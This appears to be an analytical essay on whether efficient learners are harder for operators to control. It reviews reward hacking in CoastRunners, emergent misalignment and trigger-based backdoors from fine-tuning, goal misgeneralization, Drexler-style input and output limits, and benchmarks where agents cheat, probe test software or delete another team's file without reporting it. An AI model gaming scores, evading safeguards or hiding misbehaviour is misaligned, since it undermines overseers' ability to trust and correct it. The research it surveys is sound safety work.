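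An off switch does not fit this rule. If one of the levers cuts the power, all 12 faults may lead to the same outcome, a stationary packing line. Ashby covered cases like this by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times under the same response, which divides the minimum number of outcomes by *k*. If each lever can bring two faults to the same outcome, the minimum falls from four to 12 ÷ (3 × 2) = 2. A tortoise's shell works this way too, since many kinds of bite and blow do little harm without any response from the tortoise. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, raises a similar objection. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

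A person with a working off switch can reduce a huge variety of behaviour to a single outcome, which weakens one of Aguirre's arguments. He takes Ashby's law to mean roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom, and he compares a person controlling a superintelligent system to a fern controlling General Motors. The comparison is fair only if the switch fails, is used too late, or leaves people in a state they cannot accept. Any of these could happen, but Ashby's law does not show that any of them will.

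Ashby also distinguished regulation from control. A regulator holds an outcome steady, while a controller decides what that outcome should be. If a regulator can hold any chosen outcome steady, whoever sets its target has complete control of the outcome. Defenders of skilled tools could use this point, because it means that a more skilful machine can give its operator *more* control. However, Ashby assumes that the regulator obeys the controller, which the controllability claim has to establish.

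Learning efficiency does not appear in the law. Three levers count as three however long the worker took to learn to use them. Learning can change the numbers, though. When an operator supervises an AI system, the operator is the regulator and the system's unwanted behaviours are among the disturbances. If the system picks up 12 new kinds of unwanted behaviour while it works, in addition to the original 12, an operator with three responses faces at least 24 ÷ 3 = 8 outcomes instead of four. If the operator learns instead, and has six responses to the original 12 behaviours, the minimum falls to two. But efficient learning is only one way to increase the number of different things a system does, which is what matters here. A developer could also double the number of behaviours by releasing a frozen system with more stored skills.

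### Five test cases

Ordinary examples of five familiar things vary widely both in how well people control them and in how well they learn.

| Case | Specify | Predict | Stop in time | Correct lastingly | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Chess engine | Yes | The kind of thing it does, but not its moves | Yes | Yes | Low in training, usually none during play |
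| Autopilot | Yes | Usually | Usually | The maker can, the pilot cannot | None in flight |
| Guard dog | Roughly | Roughly | Often, within earshot | Partly, by retraining | Moderate, for a narrow range of tasks |
| Human employee | Very well | Fairly well | Usually | Often, by explaining | High |

The thermostat is the best case for the controllability claim. It learns nothing, and its owner can set, predict, stop and replace it. But an owner with all four abilities may still be unable to control the temperature. Chin and colleagues point out that in a blizzard the heating may be too weak to keep the room warm.

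A chess engine is easy to control mostly because it can only make chess moves. Aguirre observes that nobody can predict the moves of a top program, because anyone who could would be able to beat it. But its owner mainly needs to know that it won't do anything except play chess, and that is predictable. Engines that train by playing themselves go through far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, so they are poor learners by Chollet's standard. Yet a general office agent might learn just as poorly, and its operator might not be able to predict what it will limit itself to doing.

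An autopilot holds the course and height that the pilot chooses, and it learns nothing in flight. The pilot can switch it off, but has to notice that something is wrong to know when to do so. Ashby remarks that a good automatic pilot prevents the passengers from knowing whether it is gusty outside. It could hide a slowly growing problem from the crew in the same way, unless the instruments show it. If the design is faulty, only the manufacturer can repair it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally defer to in a split-second emergency. Pilots have a duty to check the equipment beforehand, but they have to trust many engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work they can't fully check.

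A guard dog can learn a command from far fewer examples than a chess engine needs to learn good play, but the dog is much harder to control. Its owner can train it to bark at strangers but cannot explain to it that a particular stranger is a locksmith. It may be too excited to come when called. Retraining helps, though old habits can return.

The human employee learns best of the five and is the easiest to give complicated instructions to. A manager can say "sort out the Henderson order, but don't upset them", and a good employee will work out most of what that means. One conversation may be enough to correct a mistake for good. But the employer cannot read the employee's mind or reset their goals. Aguirre notes that an employee might follow orders perfectly without caring about the organisation's purpose. An employer can usually stop an employee by taking away their keys and passwords, but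 an employee who expects this can copy the files first.

Dogs and employees differ from thermostats in many ways besides learning, including having wants of their own, so the five cases cannot isolate the effect of learning. If the dog lost its ability to learn, it would still bite the locksmith, and its owner could no longer train it to stop.

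## Written programs and trained models

According to premise 3, a system running stored procedures either does what its operators direct or merely fails. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued about an early form of this idea in *Science* in 1960. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought machines could escape their makers' control without being more intelligent than them. Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM that improved with practice, thought Wiener's view was close to a belief in magic.

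### Wiener and Samuel

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, which could make them dangerous as well as useful. Wiener rejected the popular view that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this view to mean that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing.

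Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers machine. He explained that the simplest game programs give fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. Now and then it stops playing, works out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost, and continues with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, the checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

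Wiener also made an argument that does not depend on learning. Machines work so fast that even one no more intelligent than its makers may finish a job long before anyone understands how it did it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had the same worry about machines that learn to fight from war games, which may win on points at the cost of the nation if the rules for winning differ from what the country wants.

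Samuel replied to Wiener that September in "A Refutation". According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, it puts out only what has been put in. Pessimists Archive's version of the sentence includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

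Samuel was right that a checkers program needs no will of its own to beat its author. Its new weights follow from the rule for changing them and the games played. Wiener conceded that the machine could only change the weights on a fixed list of factors, and that it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent.

But the programmer may not know what the program will produce, or want it. Someone can write ten lines of code that find the millionth prime number, and though those lines completely determine the answer, their author may have no idea what it is. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes a similar case. A programmer intends the machine to win, and from this the machine derives an intention to give up a particular piece, which the programmer might have thought was silly. This surprise is welcome because the programmer did want to win. The factory owner did not want as many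 bottles as possible, so everything the machine derived from that goal served him badly.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments titled *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified". He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had seen the danger of machines as merely a reflection of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which fits the bottle factory. By 1981 two decades of experience supported Samuel's view, but nearly all of it was with programs that people wrote line by line.

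### Choosing rules and choosing a score

Suppose a bank wants to flag suspicious card payments. A programmer could write a rule that flags any payment over £2,000 made abroad within an hour of a payment at home. A person sets each of these conditions. If the program flags a legitimate payment, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and change it.

The bank could instead train a neural network. Its developers collect a few million past payments, each labeled as honest or fraudulent, and start with a network whose weights are random numbers. The network gives each payment a probability of fraud. A score measures how far these probabilities are from the correct labels, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The developers repeat this many times, freeze the weights and install the result.

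People chose the data, the score and the design of the network, but they did not choose the rules it now uses to tell a honeymoon from a theft, and no line of code contains those rules. The score also depends only on what the network does with the training examples, so two sets of weights that do equally well on those examples get the same score, even if they would treat next year's customers quite differently. For the same reason, the image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow could look perfect.

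Written and trained programs differ partly in degree. Large written programs often surprise their authors, and the checkers machine combined factors that a person had written down with weights that came from play. But premise 3 sounds most plausible when one thinks of a written program, where somebody decided to store each procedure, whereas a trained model stores whatever procedures training produced.

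### The boat that went in circles

In a well-known example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher score. Players get points for hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

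The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

For example, suppose each target is worth 100 points and a good racer hits 45 in a three-minute race.

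- Racing: 45 × 100 = 4,500 points
- Circling, at three targets every ten seconds: 18 circles × 3 × 100 = 5,400 points

Early in training, the boat moves more or less at random and sometimes enters the lagoon. Its score rises faster there, so training makes the moves that took it there a little more likely. As the boat reaches the lagoon more often, training also reinforces the moves that keep it circling. More generally, developers often reward steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn, but such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward (DeepMind, 2020).

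If the researchers then froze the weights, the boat would still circle in every race. It would not need further learning or desires of its own to do so.

The boat fits neither half of premise 3. It did not do what its developers wanted, but it did not simply fail either, because timing each turn to the return of the targets takes skill. A defender could answer, as Samuel might have, that the boat did exactly what OpenAI asked, and that OpenAI asked for the wrong thing. But then "does what its operators direct" means only "does whatever scores well", which is true of every successfully trained system, however dangerous. The case does not count against the weak version of the controllability claim, because the researchers could stop the boat whenever they liked.

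OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as training agents to imitate people or having people rate their attempts. It thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Another idea was to let an agent infer the goal of a race from many similar games, but OpenAI warned that an agent that had played many games with only a small penalty for driving off the road might treat doing so as unimportant even when the stakes were higher.

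### Bad code and bad answers

The boat misbehaved at the task it had trained on, where anyone watching could see it. In an experiment first published in February 2025, training on one task changed how a model behaved on quite different ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and the team's later tests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model a little further, using 6,000 new examples. Each example was a request for help with code, followed by code with a security hole and no comment or explanation. Afterwards, as one would expect, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

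The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate how harmful each answer was. They left out incoherent answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice or praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose to about 50%. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

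In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security holes, for example to teach a class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, since hiding a security hole in a stranger's program seems malicious, while writing one for a class is helpful.

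This is a problem for premise 3, because a company could do something similar by accident. It might fine-tune a general model for one job, test it on that job, and be satisfied with the results. The changes to the model's other behaviour would already be in the weights, so it could display them without learning anything further. Betley and colleagues also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, which ordinary testing would probably miss.

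The experiment is much weaker evidence against the weak version of the controllability claim. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. A model that praises tyranny in answer to an idle question has departed from its operator's directions without escaping.

Other researchers have found the effect in many settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each of its answers and had no bad examples to copy.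 The effect was easy to reverse, at least in their tests. Training on 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misaligned answers of a model that had been trained on insecure code.

Checking the training data may not prevent the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce sequences of numbers, removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

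How easily the effect arises varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of examples and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and flattery. They measured the change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

**change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)**

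If a model deceives in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, the change is 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5. Model averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and size made no clear difference. Ministral's high figure may partly reflect lost ability, because fine-tuning also made it worse at ordinary tests. Qwen's low figure may be due to its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left part of the network untouched.

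A low average can also hide specific problems. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original experiment, but they had become noticeably more discriminatory, which an operator who relied on those questions would have missed.

There is also some doubt about whether ordinary human writing has this effect, because most of the training sets that produce it come from language models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to the effect and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. A company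 that trains only on its own staff's writing may therefore face less risk than the headline figures indicate.

### What developers can read inside a model

Operators would have less to fear from unexpected behaviors stored in a model if someone could find them beforehand by inspecting it, but trained models are largely opaque. Even the developer cannot tell from a model's internals why it acts as it does or what it will do next. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which follows how patterns of activity inside a model influence one another as it produces an answer. They said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

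Researchers have done better when they already knew which fault they were looking for. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features, each of which ideally stands for something a person can recognise. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had grown most and found ten among them that strongly controlled misalignment.

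The most powerful of the ten features was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made such answers rarer. In some cases the feature became more active before the researchers' usual tests showed anything wrong, so they proposed using such features as an early warning.

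In 2026 Vetter and colleagues ran a similar search in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had never produced more than 35% in any of the four. Weakening a feature in another model brought the rate down to nearly 1%. These interventions had an impressive influence on systems that nobody can read in full. But only about 20% of the features that looked promising from their descriptions could cause misalignment, and how much a feature had changed during fine-tuning did not show how strong its effect was, so the researchers still had to test the features one by one.

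Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to play many characters from pretraining on ordinary text, and that bad examples bring out a nasty one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close various questions were to the fine-tuning examples inside the model before it was fine-tuned. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set (−1 would mean that the two always ranked in exactly opposite order). The researchers found no such consistent pattern when they told a model to act evil, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does not just switch on an evil character.

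The two explanations have different consequences for control. If the same feature caused misalignment in every model, developers could monitor or suppress it in all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment that seemed to support this. Adding a single "misalignment direction" to a model's activity led to misaligned answers up to 50% of the time, and removing it from a misaligned model corrected the misalignment.

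Li and colleagues found that such a fix may not transfer between copies of a model trained on different data. After training on bad medical advice, their model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but instead removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

If Li and colleagues are right, the effect is at least partly predictable, and prediction is one of the four abilities that control requires. Their forecast is good at ranking groups of different questions. It is much worse at predicting how the answers change when someone adds a few random characters to the end of a question, and those changes can be large. They did better with a measure fitted to the misaligned model's earlier behavior, but a developer can use that measure only after the model has become misaligned.

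All of these studies started with a known fault and compared a faulty model with a healthy one. An operator who licenses a finished model usually has neither a healthy version to compare it with nor a description of what might be wrong. It is somewhat reassuring that researchers can locate a "toxic persona" once they know to look for it, but the operator is still far from being able to inspect the model and predict what it will do.

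### Controlling what nobody can read

Drexler replies that operators do not have to read a system's internals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he accepts that deep learning produces opaque systems and says it would be unwise to count on this changing. But he thinks people can control opaque parts by controlling their inputs and outputs.

Drexler argues that a system cannot use information that is missing from everything it receives, in training and in use, unless it can infer it. Inference has limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics alone. A system's abilities are limited too, so a program trained to recognise images will not be able to prove theorems. Developers can also restrict a system's memory, computing power and time, and if they penalise it for every resource it uses, training will tend to remove abilities that its task does not need.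 Drexler compares this to a race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers because its designers optimised it for something else.

He adds that operators can learn a lot from which services a system calls on, even if they can't follow its reasoning. A system that organises food production has good reason to call on services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one for synthesising nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

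This works well when the inputs are narrow and the outputs are few and easy to check. Suppose a recycling plant uses a network that looks at photographs of bottles and sends each bottle to one of four bins. Even if nobody knows how it recognises green glass, it has never received any text and is connected only to the bins. The worst it can do is sort badly, which a worker can see by looking in the bins. The CoastRunners boat was harmless for similar reasons. Telling the machine to stop when the warehouse was full would also have saved Wiener's factory owner.

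Drexler's argument works less well for a general language model, which is trained on a large part of the web and can write almost anything. Such a model lacks hardly any information, so the first of Drexler's limits is absent from the start. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning examples contained only code, but earlier training had already given the model everything it needed to recommend enslaving humanity. This does not refute Drexler, whose argument about stripped-out abilities is about systems that developers have optimised for a limited task and charged for the resources they use. Fine-tuning a general model on 6,000 examples does not do that. But many companies adapt a general model because it is cheaper than building a narrow one, and they cannot assume that Drexler's argument applies to the result.

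Limits on outputs would still help. If an operator let the fine-tuned model return only code, and ran that code only in a sealed test environment, the model's opinions on slavery would do no harm. The security holes would still be a problem, because the limit allows insecure code. Such limits reduce what a system can do wrong but do not make it do what its operator wants, so they support the weak version of the controllability claim better than the strong one. Drexler does not promise that any particular measure will be enough, and thinks developers will have to learn from experience which ones to apply.

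Almost none of these limits depend on how efficiently a system learns. The four bins would restrict a fast learner as much as a slow one. The main exception is memory, since a system that keeps nothing from one job to the next cannot build up knowledge without its operators being aware of it.

In a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak separated the worry about control from intelligence. He was responding to an essay by Chollet that argued against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself and leaves people behind. Barak agreed with parts of the essay, and he too disliked the emphasis on intelligence and consciousness. But he wrote that if the question was whether to worry about technology whose behaviour people cannot completely predict and which could have very bad consequences, "then I am with the alarmists".

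Barak compared such technology to the weather. People once prayed to gods of the sun and sea because the weather was dangerous and seemed capricious. Forecasters still cannot predict it perfectly, but they understand how it works and can put probabilities and bounds on it, so people no longer have to think of it as having moods. Barak wanted researchers to do the same for computers by checking that a system, whether Windows 10 or an AI algorithm, behaves within certain parameters.

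By Barak's standard, the bottle sorter is safe because people can list everything it can do. Freezing the weights of the fine-tuned GPT-4o would not give its operator such a list. The operator would still learn how it responds to a question about what it would do as ruler of the world only if someone thought to ask.

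## Whether efficient learners are harder to control

If a system stays under control because it learns poorly, then better learners should be harder to control, other things being equal. There are good reasons to expect this. But operators also rely on a system's ability to learn whenever they correct it, so in at least one way a poor learner is harder to control.

### Locks and learners

Suppose a lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, keeps a machine in a room. A machine that tries the same wrong code every time will never get out. One that guesses at random will need 10,000 tries on average. One that detects the click a dial makes at the right digit will need at most 40, ten for each dial.

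The controllability claim is strongest for the machine that repeats its wrong code. Once its operator finds a safeguard that works, it will keep working because the machine doesn't change. A fast learner learns from each safeguard it meets. If the operator fits a better lock from the same maker, the machine that listened for clicks will start by listening for clicks. The operator has to get every safeguard right, because a single flawed one may be all the machine needs.

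A slow learner is also easier to test, for the reason Drexler gives in favour of fixed software. A fast learner's test results may be out of date within days.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that as AI systems need fewer examples to learn a task, their behaviour on complex tasks will depend more on how they generalize to situations unlike those in their training. This is another reason for concern, because developers can check what a system does in the situations they trained it on but have much less evidence about what it will do in others.

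This case is strong, but it does not show that fast learners are uncontrollable. If the lock seals itself after three wrong codes, the random guesser gets out about 0.03% of the time, and the listener will probably fail too unless it has practised on a similar lock.

A system can also get round a safeguard without learning anything, if it already knows another way. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode gave 22 leading models a set of cybersecurity exercises and varied only the instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without a warning and 8.5% of the time with the strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. But a warning increased cheating in four models, and much of the cheating that remained took a different form, with models looking less for published answers online and probing the software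 running the test more.

The warnings worked fairly well, but the models could get around them without learning anything new, because they already had several ways of cheating and discouraging one left the others available. A model with enough frozen skills can therefore do some of what the argument expects only from fast learners.

### Five examples or a thousand

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI system to answer guests at its 200 hotels, and the system keeps promising late check-outs without asking whether the room is free. Engineers write examples of the right reply and train the system on them. System A needs five examples and then asks first at every hotel. System B needs five examples for each hotel because it doesn't apply what it learns about one hotel to the others.

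- System A: 5 examples
- System B: 5 × 200 = 1,000 examples

If an example takes six minutes to write, correcting A takes half an hour and correcting B takes 100 hours. When the chain opens its 201st hotel, B will make the same promises there. The engineers have to think of every context in advance, and they will discover the ones they missed when guests complain. Lasting correction is one of the four abilities that make up control, and B's operator has it only in contexts where someone has already taught B the correction.

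An efficient learner also picks up bad habits from fewer examples. Suppose the training data accidentally includes five conversations in which a receptionist promised refunds to get rid of angry guests. A may start promising refunds at all 200 hotels, while B will do it at only one. B would need 1,000 such conversations to pick up the habit across the whole chain.

A is therefore easier to correct and easier to corrupt. Which matters more depends on who supplies its experience. Fast learning mostly helps the hotel chain if the chain checks the training data carefully, but it gives guests some of the control if the system learns from whatever they say to it.

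There is evidence for both effects. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment with 200 good examples, which is the kind of correction that A allows. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, well beyond the tasks on which they had learned to cheat.

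Newsroom America, an automated news site, reports that in a Harvard-affiliated preprint, 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a shortcut that a colleague had got away with, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. If this holds more widely, a bad example that an agent comes across at work can influence it even if the example was never in its training data.

### Skill that carries over without the goal

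According to premise 3, a system that meets a situation outside its training merely fails. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate a different outcome experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth ten points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

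The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" would have earned the same score, so an agent could not have learned from those levels which goal its developers meant, however long it practiced. A more efficient learner would have faced the same ambiguity sooner. It might have chosen the right goal if it already knew that people like coins, but that would be because of prior knowledge, not efficiency.

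In another experiment, the agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because the training was consistent with either colour or shape being the goal.

A third game rewarded agents for opening chests with keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

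The CoinRun fault was quite easy to reduce. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents were much more likely to go after it. This helps operators, but somebody first has to realise that the coin's position matters. A similar fault was harder to reduce in a maze where the agents had to find cheese. When the cheese could appear only in a small region around the top right corner, the agents still treated the corner as the goal. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

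Langosco and colleagues think this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent agent's accidents. Nothing was at stake in their games, but the results count against premise 3 in the same way as the CoastRunners boat.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later extended the definition from reinforcement learning to any learning system. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it has the abilities needed to do what its developers intended, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

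*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains why better learning might make an AI system harder to control. Suppose an agent plans using one part that predicts what will happen and another that judges how good it would be. If the first part improves while the second remains systematically biased, the agent makes fewer blunders but pursues the wrong thing more competently. This is a good argument that better learning can lead to loss of control, because a system could become very efficient at learning how the world works without learning anything more about what its operators want.

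Researchers have tried various remedies. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a large language model, which might supply background knowledge that the CoinRun agents lacked. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives agents that set their own targets a component that can reject targets it estimates they could not reach. Making those estimates more accurate should reduce both blunders and misgeneralized goals. This component would probably not have helped in CoinRun, though, because the agents could reach the end of the level.

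### Easy questions, sixteen times

To predict what a system will do, an operator needs it to be consistent as well as competent, and good learners are not always consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and the four questions in each group tested the same ability with slightly different details.

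The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The researchers put each question to each model six times. From these six answers they worked out the chance that four picked at random would all be right:

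**score for one question = ways to pick 4 correct answers ÷ ways to pick any 4 of the 6**

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, it scores 33% on that question, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts include no wrong answer. A group's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer in 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%.

This is a harsh measure, but it suits tasks where every error matters. If errors occurred purely at random, a model that was right 99% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time.

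Some models' errors are much more predictable than others'. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent, got 97.8% right on a single try and 97.9% when one success in four tries was enough. It nearly always fails the same questions, so an operator could learn which ones not to give it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 68.7% right on a single try, 83.6% when one success in four was enough, and 52.6% when all four had to be right. Its operator often couldn't predict whether it would answer the same question correctly the next time.

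Checking a few similar cases helps less than one might hope. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. As with system B at the hotels, good behaviour in three places is weak evidence of good behaviour in the fourth. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the detail the researchers had changed, which fits Chollet's description of models that reuse stored templates.

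Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The results therefore probably overstate how often the best models fail at ordinary office work. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but the researchers did not measure how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

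Four of the models also have scores for learning unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, in the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest game score, at 81.2%, but the lowest consistency, at 73.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the games and 92.4% on consistency, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% and 83.4%, and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% and 76.6%. Refusals explain some of Fable's low consistency, but counting every refusal and other missing answer as correct raises it only to 76.9%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the best learner is not always the most predictable system.

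### Adapting with frozen weights

A developer who freezes a model's weights stops only one kind of learning. The model can still change what it does in the middle of a task, because its next step depends on the text in its context. A frozen model that reads that the lift is broken will stop sending guests to it. If the model can write notes to a file, it can use what it discovers in later tasks. And if it can try something, read the error message and try something else, it can get around an obstacle that its training did not cover.

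OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much memory matters. In the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, the model lost its reasoning after each move and its oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so it had to work out the game again after each move.

In that setup, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. With the same weights and a better memory, it scored 38.3% and spent less time thinking before each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

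Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by changing how a model works on the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, this scored about 99% on the public games without changing the weights. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with the stronger model and kept the better result, which raised the overall score.

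A model that does not learn may therefore still adapt. It may forget everything at the end of a session but find a way round a safeguard before then. Repetition alone can be enough. If a frozen model has a 2% chance of getting past a safeguard on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

Operators cannot assume that a system is a poor learner just because its developers froze its weights. Chollet's measure of intelligence has to apply to the whole system, including its notes and tools. Otherwise, operators will misclassify some very adaptable systems as controllable tools.

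However, the same facts give operators a kind of control that they lack over people. An operator can limit a model's attempts, end the session or wipe its notes, which is like making an employee forget a trick for getting round the expenses policy. These measures lower performance, as the drop from 38.3% to 13.3% shows.

It may also be hard to build a system that both adapts well and keeps notes people can read. GPT-6 Astra did far better with the provider adapter than with its own written notes, but ARC Prize describes the reasoning state that the adapter preserves as opaque. ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned the games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. This is an efficient way to play a strange game, but a supervisor would have to learn the shorthand to follow the model's plans.

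### Learning scores and cheating rates

If efficient learners are harder to control, one might expect models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 to break more rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

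| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 16 out of 16 on Humanity's First Exam | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 56.8% | 62.8% |

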